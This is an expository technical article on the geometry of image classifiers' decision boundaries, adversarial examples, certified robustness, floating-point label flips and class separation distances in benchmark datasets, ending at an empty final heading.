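# Decision boundaries of deep image classifiers and inputs that lie arbitrarily close to them

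## Images as points and classifiers as partitions of pixel space

A deep image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". It labels every possible image, even coloured noise, and so divides the space of possible images into regions, one per label. The surfaces between these regions are the classifier's decision boundaries. If an image lies close enough to a boundary, a change too small for a person to see can move it across the boundary and give it a different label. The position and shape of the boundaries therefore affect how far people can trust a single label, and how far an explanation of that label also applies to similar images.

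### Pixel space and its distances

A digital colour image is a list of numbers giving the red, green and blue values of each pixel. Image files commonly store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32×32 pixels. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes files that store each image as one byte for the label, followed by 1,024 bytes of red values, 1,024 of green and 1,024 of blue. If each colour value is divided by 255, the image is a point with 3,072 coordinates between 0 and 1. In general, a colour image of h×w pixels has 3hw coordinates, so an image of 224×224 pixels, a common input size for networks trained on larger photographs, has 150,528.

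These points lie in what is called pixel space. All images of one size form a cube with sides of length 1 and one dimension per coordinate. 8-bit images occupy only a grid inside the cube, with steps of 1/255 along each axis. The network accepts any real numbers, however, so its regions and boundaries also run between the grid points.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines three commonly used measures of distance between two images. L-infinity distance is the largest difference in any single coordinate. L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. L0 distance is the number of coordinates that differ, though for colour images Carlini and Wagner count altered pixels instead, so a change to all three colours of one pixel counts once.

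The same change to an image can be small by one measure and large by another. The table compares a faint change to the whole image with a drastic change to one pixel.

| Change | L-infinity | L2 | L0 (coordinates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every coordinate by 8/255, 32×32 image | 0.031 | 1.74 | 3,072 |
| Every coordinate by 8/255, 224×224 image | 0.031 | 12.2 | 150,528 |
| One pixel from black to white, either size | 1 | 1.73 | 3 |

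In the smaller image, the two changes have almost the same L2 distance, although one shifts every pixel slightly and the other changes only one pixel. When every coordinate moves by the same amount ε, the L2 distance is ε times the square root of the number of coordinates, so it grows sevenfold from the smaller image to the larger one while the L-infinity distance stays at ε. An L2 distance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the image size.

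None of these measures matches human perception closely, as Carlini and Wagner concede. The measures compare images one coordinate at a time, without regard to which pixels are neighbours. If a finely textured photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, it looks the same to a person, but most of its coordinates change.

### Scores, labels and gradients

A classifier computes one number for each class, the class score (often called a logit), and labels the image with the highest-scoring class. Most classifiers also use the softmax function to convert the scores into numbers that add up to 1. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by their total. For example, if a network with three classes gives an image the scores 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for truck, softmax turns these into 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. People commonly read the largest of these numbers as the classifier's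 confidence in "cat". Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so it does not affect the label.

The score gap is the highest score minus the second-highest, which is 2 in the example. The ratio of the largest softmax value to the second-largest is e raised to the power of the gap, or about 7.4 here. When the gap is zero, the two leading classes tie.

The gradient of a score with respect to the pixels has one entry per coordinate, giving the rate at which the score changes as that coordinate increases and the others stay fixed. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes such gradients efficiently. For a small enough change to the image, the score changes by approximately the sum of each coordinate's change times its gradient entry. If no coordinate may change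 by more than ε, this sum is largest when every coordinate moves by ε in the direction of its entry's sign, and the score then rises by about ε times the sum of the entries' absolute values.

### Why a ReLU network is linear in pieces

For a large family of networks, this approximation is exact within a small neighbourhood of almost any input. A network computes its scores in layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function to the result. In many image classifiers, this function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A ReLU unit is on when the result is positive, and outputs it unchanged; otherwise it is off and outputs zero.

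For all inputs that share one pattern of on and off units, each unit either applies the same fixed weights or returns zero. The layers therefore reduce to a single affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant, and the scores equal V times the input plus a, with one matrix V and one vector a for the whole set. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, derive V and a explicitly and also describe the set. Under a fixed pattern, each unit's sum is also an affine function of the input, so requiring the unit to stay on or off confines the input to one side of a flat surface. A network with N hidden units imposes N such requirements, and the inputs that meet all of them form a polytope, a convex body with flat faces. The description extends to networks with convolutional and residual layers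 and with average or max pooling, which covers many standard image classifiers.

Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, illustrate the construction with a network that has two inputs, three units in its first layer and one in its second. Each first-layer unit switches on or off along a straight line, and the three lines divide the plane into seven regions. The second-layer unit switches along a line that bends wherever it crosses one of these three, because the first layer's output follows a different formula on each side. The bent line passes through six of the seven regions and splits each in two, making thirteen regions in total.

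Pixel space contains far more pieces. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, counted them in a single two-dimensional slice through three images of different classes. The slice contained 12,817 pieces for a small classifier trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 78,178 for one trained on Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures). Gaines and Bi proved that in fully connected networks, where every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, the pieces, which are polytopes, have on average at most twice as many neighbours as the space has dimensions. This holds for almost every setting of the weights, whatever the network's width and depth. For a 32×32 colour image, the average is therefore at most 6,144 neighbours. Computing the entire arrangement is intractable for most networks.

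The pieces are also small. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) measured the distance from an input to the nearest face of its polytope. They divided the absolute value of each unit's sum by the length of that sum's gradient and took the smallest result. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the typical distance stayed between about 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of neurons, or about 0.002 to 0.0075 for a network with 200 neurons.

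Inside one polytope the gradient of every score is constant, and at a face it can jump. A face is not generally a decision boundary, because crossing it changes the formula for the scores but need not change which score is highest. The top two scores can also change places inside a polytope, far from any face. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) therefore distinguish linear regions from decision regions in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*.

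### Decision regions, boundaries and boundary distance

The decision region of a class is the set of all inputs for which that class alone has the highest score. A region in this sense need not be connected: it may consist of several separate parts. For the boundary, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, give a definition that works for any network. Write N for the network, p(N(x)) for the class or tied classes with the highest score at the input x, and d for a measure of distance. The decision boundary B(N) is the set of points x with this property: for every ε > 0 there are inputs y and z such that

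d(x, y) < ε, d(x, z) < ε and p(N(y)) ≠ p(N(z)).

However small a neighbourhood one draws around a boundary point, then, it contains inputs with different predicted labels.

At every boundary point the two highest scores are equal, because a network's scores vary continuously with the input. If one class led by any positive gap at x, it would keep the lead throughout some neighbourhood of x, and x would not be a boundary point. In a ReLU network the difference between two scores is linear inside each polytope, and the points where it is zero normally form a flat piece with one dimension fewer than pixel space. The whole boundary consists of these pieces, joined at the faces of the polytopes. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) explains that finding the nearest point on one piece is easy, and that the difficulty lies in the number of pieces and how they fit together.

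The boundary distance of an input is its distance to the nearest point of the decision boundary. It depends on how distance is measured, so a boundary distance of 0.03 in L-infinity is a very different finding from 0.03 in L2. In practice, researchers mostly bound it from above and below. A nearby input with another label gives an upper bound, and a proof that all inputs within some radius share the same label gives a lower bound.

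### Score gap and boundary distance

The score gap and the boundary distance are different quantities in different units, though both seem to express how secure a label is. Multiplying all the weights and constants of a network's last layer by ten makes every score gap ten times as large. The order of the scores stays the same at every input, so no label changes and the boundary does not move. For the same reason, labels stay the same when engineers divide all scores by a constant, called the temperature, to make softmax values less extreme.

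The missing quantity is the steepness of the gap. Take a purely linear classifier with two classes, for 32×32 colour images. Suppose that the score gap at some image is 10, which corresponds to a softmax value of 99.995 per cent, and that each of the 3,072 coordinates changes the gap at a rate of 0.2. If every coordinate moves in the direction that lowers the gap, the gap reaches zero after a step of 10 / (3,072 × 0.2) = 0.016 in each, a little over 4/255. For a linear classifier the L-infinity boundary distance is thus the gap divided by the sum of the absolute entries of its gradient. The L2 boundary distance is the gap divided by the gradient's L2 length, here 0.90. (Both formulas assume that the nearest boundary point lies inside the cube of valid images.)

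Trained networks behave the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues shifted every pixel of the MNIST test digits by 0.25, up or down according to the sign of a gradient, which left the digits easy for a person to read. A network built from maxout units, which are also piecewise linear, mislabelled 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. A softmax value that high requires a score gap of at least 3.7. The network labelled nearly all of the original digits correctly, so almost every mislabelled image had an input with a different label within an L-infinity distance of 0.25. The line between the two inputs must cross a decision boundary.

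If the gap between class scores is known to fall by no more than K per unit of distance, the decision boundary is at least the gap divided by K away. Without a known limit, we can infer little about the distance even from a small gap, because the boundary may still be far away where the scores are nearly flat.

### Adversarial examples and local explanations

The altered digits are adversarial examples, which are images with a small change that alters the classifier's label but not the correct one. The original and altered images can look identical to a person. Szegedy and colleagues first observed adversarial examples in 2013, according to *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). Carlini and Wagner caused Inception v3, a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes, to mislabel photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

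A local explanation describes a classifier's behaviour at one input, often with a simple model meant to hold in a region around it. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed "local explanation vectors". For a classifier with two classes, these are the gradient of one class's probability at the input. Later methods instead fit a simple model nearby or look for a similar input with another label. The 2009 paper's study of iris flowers shows why an explanation might need to be local. *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *Iris versicolor*, and *Iris virginica* has larger ones, so larger petals can count for or against *versicolor*, depending on the flower.

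## What it means to be arbitrarily close to a boundary

Every classifier that uses at least two labels has a decision boundary, and some inputs lie within any given distance of it, however small. This follows from the shape of pixel space alone, so it holds for every architecture and training method. The claim is weak, however, because these inputs may be images that no camera would ever record.

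### Why every classifier has a boundary

Suppose an image x has the label "cat" and an image z has the label "dog". Every point on the straight line between them is a valid image, a blend (1 − t)x + tz with t between 0 and 1. If the midpoint has the label "cat", we keep the half from the midpoint to z. Otherwise, we keep the half from x to the midpoint. Either way, one end of the remaining segment has the label "cat" and the other does not.

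Each repetition halves the segment, and the segments shrink to a single point. Any neighbourhood of that point eventually contains a whole segment, and therefore two inputs with different labels, so the point is a boundary point by definition. For 32×32 colour images, the original pair is at most √3,072 ≈ 55.4 apart in L2, so thirty halvings produce two inputs with different labels less than 10⁻⁷ apart.

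The proof requires a connected input space but assumes nothing about the classifier, not even that its scores vary continuously. If there were no boundary points, every input would have a neighbourhood with a single label. The "cat" inputs would then form one open set and all other inputs another, but a connected space cannot be split into two disjoint, non-empty open sets. If the input space consisted of two separate pieces, a classifier could give each piece its own label and have no boundary.

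### A linear example

Suppose a classifier labels images of only two grey pixels, a and b, as "light" when 3a + 4b − 5 is positive and "dark" when it is negative. The boundary is the line 3a + 4b − 5 = 0. At the image (1, 0.6), the expression equals 3 + 2.4 − 5 = 0.4. The expression's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the L2 distance to the boundary is 0.4 / 5 = 0.08. The nearest boundary point is (0.952, 0.536).

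Other "light" images are closer to the line. The image (1, 0.5) lies on the line, and for any small distance δ, the "light" image (1, 0.5 + δ) is 0.8δ from the line. For example, the image (1, 0.500001) is 0.0000008 away.

A collection of inputs is "arbitrarily close" to the boundary if, for every positive distance, it contains an input nearer than that. A smaller distance may require a different input, because each image is at a fixed distance from the boundary. The image (1, 0.6), for example, is 0.08 away. Only a point on the boundary itself is nearer than every positive distance, so for any other single image it is more informative to give the distance.

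### The version for stored images

The halving argument soon stops working for 8-bit images because the grid has no more points between the two images, so we use a walk in single steps instead. The walk starts at the image labelled "cat" and changes one colour value by one grey level at a time until it reaches the image labelled "dog". For 32×32 colour images this takes at most 3,072 × 255 = 783,360 steps. Since the labels at the start and end differ, some step must change the label, and the images before and after that step differ by only one grey level in one channel of one pixel. Repeatedly halving the walk finds such a pair with at most 20 evaluations of the classifier.

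For stored images, "arbitrarily close" means "adjacent". Adjacent files are 1/255, or about 0.004, apart in both L-infinity and L2, which is the smallest possible distance between two different files. In the two-pixel example, the files (255, 127) and (255, 128) are adjacent, but the first is "dark" and the second is "light".

The images along the walk do not look natural. If the walk changes the pixels from top to bottom, the intermediate images show the upper part of the dog picture above the lower part of the cat picture. The label may change at one of these collages.

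### Why no classifier can be robust everywhere

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, call a classifier ε-locally robust at an input if it gives the same label to every input within distance ε. No classifier with two or more labels can have this property at every input, for any fixed ε above zero. If one did, we could move from any image to any other in steps shorter than ε, and the label would stay the same at each step. Every pair of images would therefore share a label, so the classifier would have only one label. For stored images, the same argument rules out every ε of 1/255 or more.

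Better training can change where the boundary runs, but it cannot remove this limit. One response is to demand robustness only at realistic images. This demand is consistent if realistic images of different classes are far enough apart, a property called r-separation. Leino and colleagues proved that two inputs with different labels must be more than 2ε apart if the classifier is ε-locally robust at both. It is hard to decide, however, which images are realistic. The demand may be possible to meet on a finite test set. But if a cat picture can be deformed into a dog picture through images that all count as realistic, no classifier that labels the two pictures differently can be robust at every realistic image.

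*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) instead requires robustness only for inputs that the classifier assigns to a class with confidence of at least δ. A given kind of change to these inputs must not change their label, and the task is to find the smallest δ for which this is true. Inputs near the boundary are exempt if their confidence is below δ.

The other response is to let the classifier abstain. Leino and colleagues add an extra label, ⊥, for "no reliable answer". They call a classifier ε-globally robust if, for any two inputs within ε of each other, it gives both the same label or gives at least one of them ⊥. A band of inputs labeled ⊥ then separates the regions of the ordinary labels.

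Their construction relies on a limit to how fast the scores can change. Suppose the scores are 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for truck, and none can change by more than 2 per unit of distance. The gap of 2 between cat and dog shrinks by at most 4 per unit, so the boundary is at least 0.5 away. The network answers "cat" if the required radius is 0.4 and abstains, returning ⊥, if it is 0.6. Every answer other than ⊥ therefore comes with a certified radius.

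The network can guarantee global robustness at ε by checking a radius of only ε/2 around each input. If two inputs no more than ε apart had different ordinary labels, their midpoint would lie within ε/2 of both, so it would need both labels at once.

*Beyond Robustness* (2021) notes that any classifier can be converted in a similar way, so that it keeps its labels where an analysis has shown it to be stable and abstains elsewhere. The drawback is that some inputs get no answer, and a classifier that always abstained would also satisfy the definition. On MNIST, with an L2 radius of 1.58, the network of Leino and colleagues gave a correct and certified answer for 63 per cent of the test digits and abstained or was wrong on the rest.

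A classifier that can abstain still has decision boundaries, because ⊥ is itself a label and the existence proof applies to it. If the classifier in the two-pixel example abstains within 0.1 of the line, its new boundaries are 3a + 4b = 4.5 and 3a + 4b = 5.5. A tiny alteration to an image arbitrarily close to the second boundary can still switch the output between "light" and ⊥, but a tiny alteration can no longer turn "light" into "dark".

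### Three claims about closeness

The existence proof shows that some inputs lie arbitrarily close to a boundary, but not that ordinary images are close to one or that images with different correct labels are close to each other.

An artificial example shows that these claims differ. Suppose the only ordinary images are night photographs, with a mean brightness between 0.18 and 0.20, and day photographs, with a mean between 0.80 and 0.82. A classifier labels an image "day" when its mean exceeds 0.5. Changing every coordinate by less than 0.3 changes the mean by less than 0.3, so every ordinary image is at least 0.3 from the boundary in L-infinity distance. Night and day photographs are at least 0.6 apart. Yet a uniform grey image with brightness 0.5 + δ lies within δ of the boundary, however small δ is.

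If we lower the threshold to 0.21, the classifier still labels every photograph correctly, and the two classes are as far apart as before. But brightening any night photograph slightly is now enough to change its label to "day". Ordinary images can therefore lie close to a boundary even when the classes are well separated.

If a classifier correctly labels two images of different classes that are a distance d apart, the line between them crosses the decision boundary, so at least one of the images lies within d/2 of it. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) describes the most favourable placement, in which the boundary passes midway between the closest pairs. If the classifier gives two such images the same label, and so mislabels one, the boundary may be far from both.

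The claims also require different evidence. A proof can establish that inputs exist near a boundary. The distance from ordinary images to the boundary depends on the network, so researchers have to measure it. The distance between classes depends only on the images and their correct labels, so researchers can study it without a network.

### A boundary without volume and a band with volume

Burfitt and colleagues state that when a two-class network with smooth activation functions is trained by gradient descent from random initial weights, its decision boundary has, with probability 1, one dimension fewer than the input space. Such a boundary has zero volume, like a surface in three-dimensional space, so an image drawn uniformly at random from pixel space almost never falls exactly on it. This can fail for rules that are not networks. For example, if a rule assigns labels by whether the first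 coordinate is rational, every input is a boundary point.

The band of inputs within a distance δ of the boundary always has positive volume, because it includes all inputs within δ of any one boundary point. In the two-pixel example, the boundary crosses the unit square along a length of 0.83, so the band within 0.01 on either side covers about 1.7 per cent of the square. A band one-tenth as wide covers about one-tenth as much. Burfitt and colleagues use a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939 to show that, for smooth boundaries in any dimension and small δ, the volume of the band grows in proportion to δ and to the size of the boundary. They use this result to compare the boundaries of networks by sampling random inputs and counting how many have an adversarial example within δ.

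In a high-dimensional space, even a narrow band around a decision boundary can contain nearly all inputs. Suppose a classifier compares an image's mean brightness with 0.5, and its inputs are 32×32 colour noise images in which every value is random between 0 and 1. The L2 distance from such an image to the boundary is typically about 0.29, and about 99.7 per cent of the images lie within 0.87 of it. By comparison, opposite corners of the cube of possible images are 55.4 apart. This result is for noise images and may not hold for photographs.

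### The nearest flip point and the nearest different label

Naming the nearest input with another label is not always a way to describe how secure a label is, because in pixel space there may be no such input. The "light" image (1, 0.6) has "dark" images at distances of 0.081, 0.0801, 0.08001 and so on, but none at exactly 0.08, because the only candidate, (0.952, 0.536), lies on the boundary, where the two labels tie. Whichever "dark" image one picks, another is closer. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) object to defining a counterfactual explanation as the closest input with a different label, because no input meets that definition when the model is continuous. Giving ties to "dark" would fix the definition for "light" images but not for "dark" ones.

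Yousefzadeh and O'Leary look instead for the nearest flip point, a point on the boundary where the two highest class scores are equal. One always exists within the cube when the classifier uses two labels there, because the boundary includes all its limit points and the cube is bounded. For an input x with predicted class i and a rival class j, they solve the problem

minimise the distance from x to z, subject to s_i(z) = s_j(z) and s_k(z) ≤ s_i(z) for every other class k,

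where s denotes the softmax values. Repeating this for each rival and keeping the closest solution gives the boundary distance. The problem is non-convex, which means that a solver can stop at a point that is closer than its neighbours but not the closest overall. Any flip point that it finds still gives an upper bound on the boundary distance, and Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used such points to measure a trained network.

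For stored images, the nearest file with a different label does exist because there are only finitely many files, though several may tie. It may not be at the nearest flip point. In the two-pixel example, the file (255, 153) represents the image (1, 0.6). The nearest "dark" file is (242, 137), at a distance of 0.0808, slightly farther than the flip point at 0.08.

### Rounding and hardware

The arithmetic so far has been exact, but computers usually run networks with floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. They round after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) gives an example with one significant digit. Adding 7 and 4 gives 11, which rounds to 10, and subtracting 5 leaves 5. Subtracting 5 from 4 first and then adding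 7 gives 6.

In one study, fixed image classifiers run on 75 hardware configurations gave up to 26 different softmax outputs for the same model and input. CPUs split sums into parts differently depending on their instruction sets and number of cores. Graphics processors (GPUs) choose a convolution algorithm by timing several at the start of each session, so even one chip can give different outputs in different sessions. The label rarely changed for natural images.

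In effect, each platform has its own slightly displaced boundary, and an input between two of these boundaries gets a different label on each platform. In *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) measured the displacement for a linear classifier with 1,000 coordinates and 64-bit numbers. They started on the exact boundary and moved away in steps of 10⁻¹². Across all the orders of addition they simulated, label changes became rarer and stopped after 2,400 steps. In 1,000 real runs on a GPU, the changes stopped after 700 steps. By running other calculations on the same GPU, the researchers could make points inside this zone receive a chosen label at least 82.7 per cent of the time.

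Trained image classifiers have such zones too. In *iNNformant*, Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021) altered a picture of a shirt from Fashion-MNIST until an AMD processor labelled it "Shirt" with 50.00011 per cent confidence and two older Intel processors labelled it "Coat" with 49.99996 per cent. They could tell one type of processor from three others with 70.5 per cent of 400 Fashion-MNIST images and 28.25 per cent of 400 CIFAR-10 images. Their inputs had finer gradations than image files allow, and they left open whether such inputs could still distinguish processors after rounding to 8 bits.

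In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) found valid 8-bit images that the same network labels differently depending on which software library carries out its matrix calculations. They compared six libraries. For each pair, they repeatedly adjusted an image to favour one label under the first library and a different label under the second, which kept the image near the boundary. They rounded the image to 8 bits at every step. The search succeeded for every pair. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 9 to 18 per cent when both libraries were for ordinary processors and about 95 per cent when one was Nvidia's GPU library.

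Almost all of these images lay in small pockets of other inputs with conflicting labels. When the libraries being compared were for ordinary processors, the pockets rarely extended beyond 100 floating-point steps. For a colour value between 0.5 and 1, 100 steps is about 0.000006, far less than one grey level.

For ordinary photographs, 32-bit rounding seems to matter very little. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four image classifiers for use with other software and compared their labels on 7,854 photographs. Conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic changed no labels. Some conversions to much coarser 8-bit arithmetic inside the network ruined the accuracy, and the four that preserved it still changed between 2.4 and 4.1 per cent of the labels. In one of those four, accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points because 102 corrected errors nearly offset 114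 new ones.

Rounding inside a network changes the scores directly, so the score gap predicts the resulting label changes better than the distance to the boundary does. Rane ranked photographs by the difference between their two largest softmax values. For one small network, 84 per cent of the label changes under one 8-bit conversion were in the tenth of photographs with the smallest difference.

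## How close images of different classes come in pixel space

In the standard test datasets, the distance between the closest images of different classes is several times larger than the changes that usually fool a classifier. People can construct images of different classes that are much closer together.

### Distances in four benchmark collections

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L-infinity distance between classes in the MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Restricted ImageNet datasets. SVHN contains digits from photographs of house numbers. Restricted ImageNet groups photographs from some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into nine broad categories, such as dog, bird and fish.

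For every test image and every training image, Yang and colleagues searched the whole training set for the nearest image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance they found for the test images and for the training images. The perturbation size is the largest L-infinity change researchers usually allow when testing whether a small alteration can change a network's label.

| Collection | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual perturbation size |
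|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

In CIFAR-10, every test image differs from every training image of another class by at least 0.220, or 56 grey levels out of 255, in some colour value. That is about seven times the usual perturbation size. The ratio is about eight for MNIST, three and a half for SVHN and 45 for Restricted ImageNet.

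Classes are r-separated if any two examples of different classes are at least 2r apart, so the largest possible r is half the smallest distance between such examples. If r is greater than the perturbation size, no input lies within that size of two examples with different labels, so a classifier can in principle assign the correct label to every input within that distance of an example. All four datasets meet this condition. The margin is narrowest for SVHN, where r is 0.047 and the perturbation size is 0.031.

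Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, obtained the same minimum distance for CIFAR-10 when they pooled the training and test images. Half of that distance is 0.106, or 27 grey levels. They propose testing classifiers with random noise of this strength, because a better classifier could avoid any accuracy loss it causes.

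Yang and colleagues had to remove a few images to reach these figures. One SVHN image appears twice in the training set, labelled once as 1 and once as 5, so the distance between those classes was zero. The closest remaining pair was also labelled 5 and 1, and the 1 was clearly a labelling error. Removing three of the 73,257 training images raised the minimum to 0.094. In Restricted ImageNet, three pictures each appear twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two other training images were very noisy.

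### Why separated classes allow a classifier that is accurate and robust

Yang and colleagues also proved that if classes are r-separated, some classifier correctly labels every image that can occur and keeps that label for all changes up to size r. Their classifier gives each input the class of the nearest such image, which need not be in the training set.

Every image of another class is at least 2r from a cat image x. If x is moved by less than r to a new point x′, the triangle inequality implies that those images are still more than r from x′. Since x itself is less than r from x′, the nearest example to x′ is a cat, and the label stays the same. With the CIFAR-10 figures, an input 0.05 from a cat image is at least 0.212 − 0.05 = 0.162 from every image of another class.

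The published proof expresses this with scores. Write X_i for the set of all images of class i. The score of class i is

f_i(x) = dist(x, X_i) / r,

and the classifier chooses the class with the smallest score. A distance to a set cannot change faster than the input moves, so no score changes by more than 1/r per unit of distance. At a cat image the cat score is 0 and every other score is at least 2. After a move of length r, the cat score is at most 1 and the others are at least 1, so cat still has the lowest score or, at worst, ties for it. The boundary is therefore at least r away.

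The theorem bears on an older argument that accuracy and robustness must conflict. That argument relied on an artificial distribution in which one feature gives the correct label except for occasional errors, while the other features follow a bell curve centred on a different value for each class. Because bell curves have no outer limit, some examples of each class fall among those of the other, and the classes are not r-separated for any r, however far apart their centres are. Yang and colleagues reply that real image classes do not overlap in this way at the perturbation sizes in use. They cite two earlier studies that used optimal transport to calculate a lower bound on any classifier's error on standard datasets, and found that it was zero at typical perturbation sizes.

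### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers all images that can occur, but the measurements cover only a finite sample. Adding images to the sample can reduce the smallest distance between classes but can't increase it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that even if some images of different classes are very close, such images are too rare to turn up in the test sets. That supports a claim about accuracy on test sets like these, but only a weaker claim about all photographs of cats and dogs.

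The proof also gives no way to find the classifier, because computing the distance to the set of all possible cat images requires knowing that set. To show that an ordinary network could represent a suitable classifier, Yang and colleagues trained networks on the test images as well as the training images. On CIFAR-10, such a network labelled 100 per cent of the test images correctly, and 99.99 per cent after an attack with a perturbation size of 0.031. An attack searches for a change that alters the label but can miss one, so the accuracy after an attack is not a proven figure. Without access to the test images, the most robust network they trained labelled 84.7 per cent correctly before an attack and 52.3 per cent after. Suitable weights therefore exist at this perturbation size, and the difficulty is in learning them.

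A control experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that separation between classes is little evidence that they can be learned. They randomly reassigned the labels in each dataset and measured the distances again. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance from a test image to a training image with a different label fell from 0.220 to 0.098, while the average fell only from 0.479 to 0.475. Yang and colleagues emphasise the fall in the minimum, which indicates that the closest images tend to share a class. But 0.098 is still more than twice the usual perturbation size of 0.031, so the same construction yields a classifier that reproduces the random labels perfectly and is robust at that size. No one could learn from the training images to predict random labels for new ones. Separation at 0.031 is therefore partly a result of how thinly 60,000 images are spread through a space of 3,072 dimensions, regardless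 of what they show.

### How L-infinity distance flatters separation

In L-infinity, a single colour value is enough to put two images far apart. If we brighten the red value of one pixel in a photograph of a horse by 0.25, the new image is 0.25 from the original. That is more than the distance between the closest CIFAR-10 images of different classes, although a person would see the same horse. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so nearly any two unrelated images differ by at least 0.2 in at least one of them.

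Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, measured distances between images in several datasets, using L0 and L2 as well as L-infinity. The table shows the smallest distances between a test image and a training image of another class. It includes CIFAR-100, with 100 classes of small photographs, and STL-10, with ten classes of 96×96-pixel photographs.

| Collection | Coordinates | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
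|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 47 | 2.78 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 840 | 2.84 | 0.220 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 0 | 0 | 0.114 |
| STL-10 | 27,648 | 11,225 | 12.93 | 0.345 |

Dividing an L2 distance by the square root of the number of coordinates gives a typical difference per coordinate. For CIFAR-10 this is 2.84 / 55.4 = 0.051, or 13 grey levels. The closest pair in L2 is therefore much more alike than one would expect from the L-infinity minimum of 56 grey levels, though the two minima may belong to different pairs. One pair agrees exactly in 2,232 of its 3,072 colour values (L0 column), perhaps because both pictures have a plain white or black background.

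In L2, the usual perturbations also look larger relative to the distance between classes. Changing every coordinate by 8/255 gives a perturbation of L2 length 1.74, which is more than half of 2.84. This perturbation still cannot reach the midpoint between two CIFAR-10 images of different classes. Two such images differ by at least 0.21 in at least one coordinate, so their midpoint differs from each image by at least 0.105 in that coordinate, while the perturbation changes each coordinate by only 0.031.

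The CIFAR-100 row cannot be right. An L0 distance of zero means the two images are identical, so their L-infinity distance must also be zero. The zeros are more believable, because other researchers have found identical CIFAR-100 images with different labels.

### Why a nearest neighbour can belong to the wrong class

Labelling a new image by copying the label of the nearest training image works badly on photographs, even if the classes are well separated. Park and colleagues found that with L-infinity distance this rule correctly labels 78.9 per cent of MNIST test digits but only 18.2 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing would give 10 per cent. With L2 distance the figures are 96.9 and 35.5 per cent.

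A nearest-neighbour classifier can make errors even when the classes are r-separated, because r-separation sets a minimum distance between images of different classes but no maximum distance between images of the same class. Suppose that a new photograph of a truck is 0.30 from the nearest training image of a frog and 0.35 from the nearest training image of a truck. The classes can still be separated by 0.21, but the nearest-neighbour rule labels the photograph a frog. Yang and colleagues' classifier avoids this error only because it compares the input with every possible truck image, including the new photograph itself. They note that their classifier differs from the nearest-neighbour rule on any finite sample.

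Park and colleagues add a second condition, clustering, which requires any two images of the same class to be at most 2R apart. They call the data aligned if r is greater than R, so that every pair within a class is closer than every pair from different classes. The nearest-neighbour rule then makes no errors, since any training image of the correct class is nearer than every image of another class. None of the collections they measured is aligned. In each one, the largest L-infinity distance within a class is 1.0, the maximum possible, because two images are that far apart if even one pixel is black in one and white in the other.

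They conclude from this, contrary to Yang and colleagues, that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is intrinsic to pixel space. The measurements do not establish that. Alignment guarantees that the nearest-neighbour rule succeeds, but the rule can also succeed without it. On MNIST the rule is right 96.9 per cent of the time in L2, although some digits of the same class are more than 15 apart and the closest digits of different classes are 2.78 apart. The failure of one rule also does not show that every accurate classifier must be fragile.

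The low scores show that pixel distance is a poor guide to what a photograph depicts. Park and colleagues also applied the nearest-neighbour rule, with the same L2 distance, to the outputs of the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10. The rule's accuracy was 92.8 per cent, almost exactly that of the network itself, because the layers had brought images of the same class together. When the researchers attacked the network with a perturbation size of 8/255, both accuracies fell to zero.

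### Identical images with different labels

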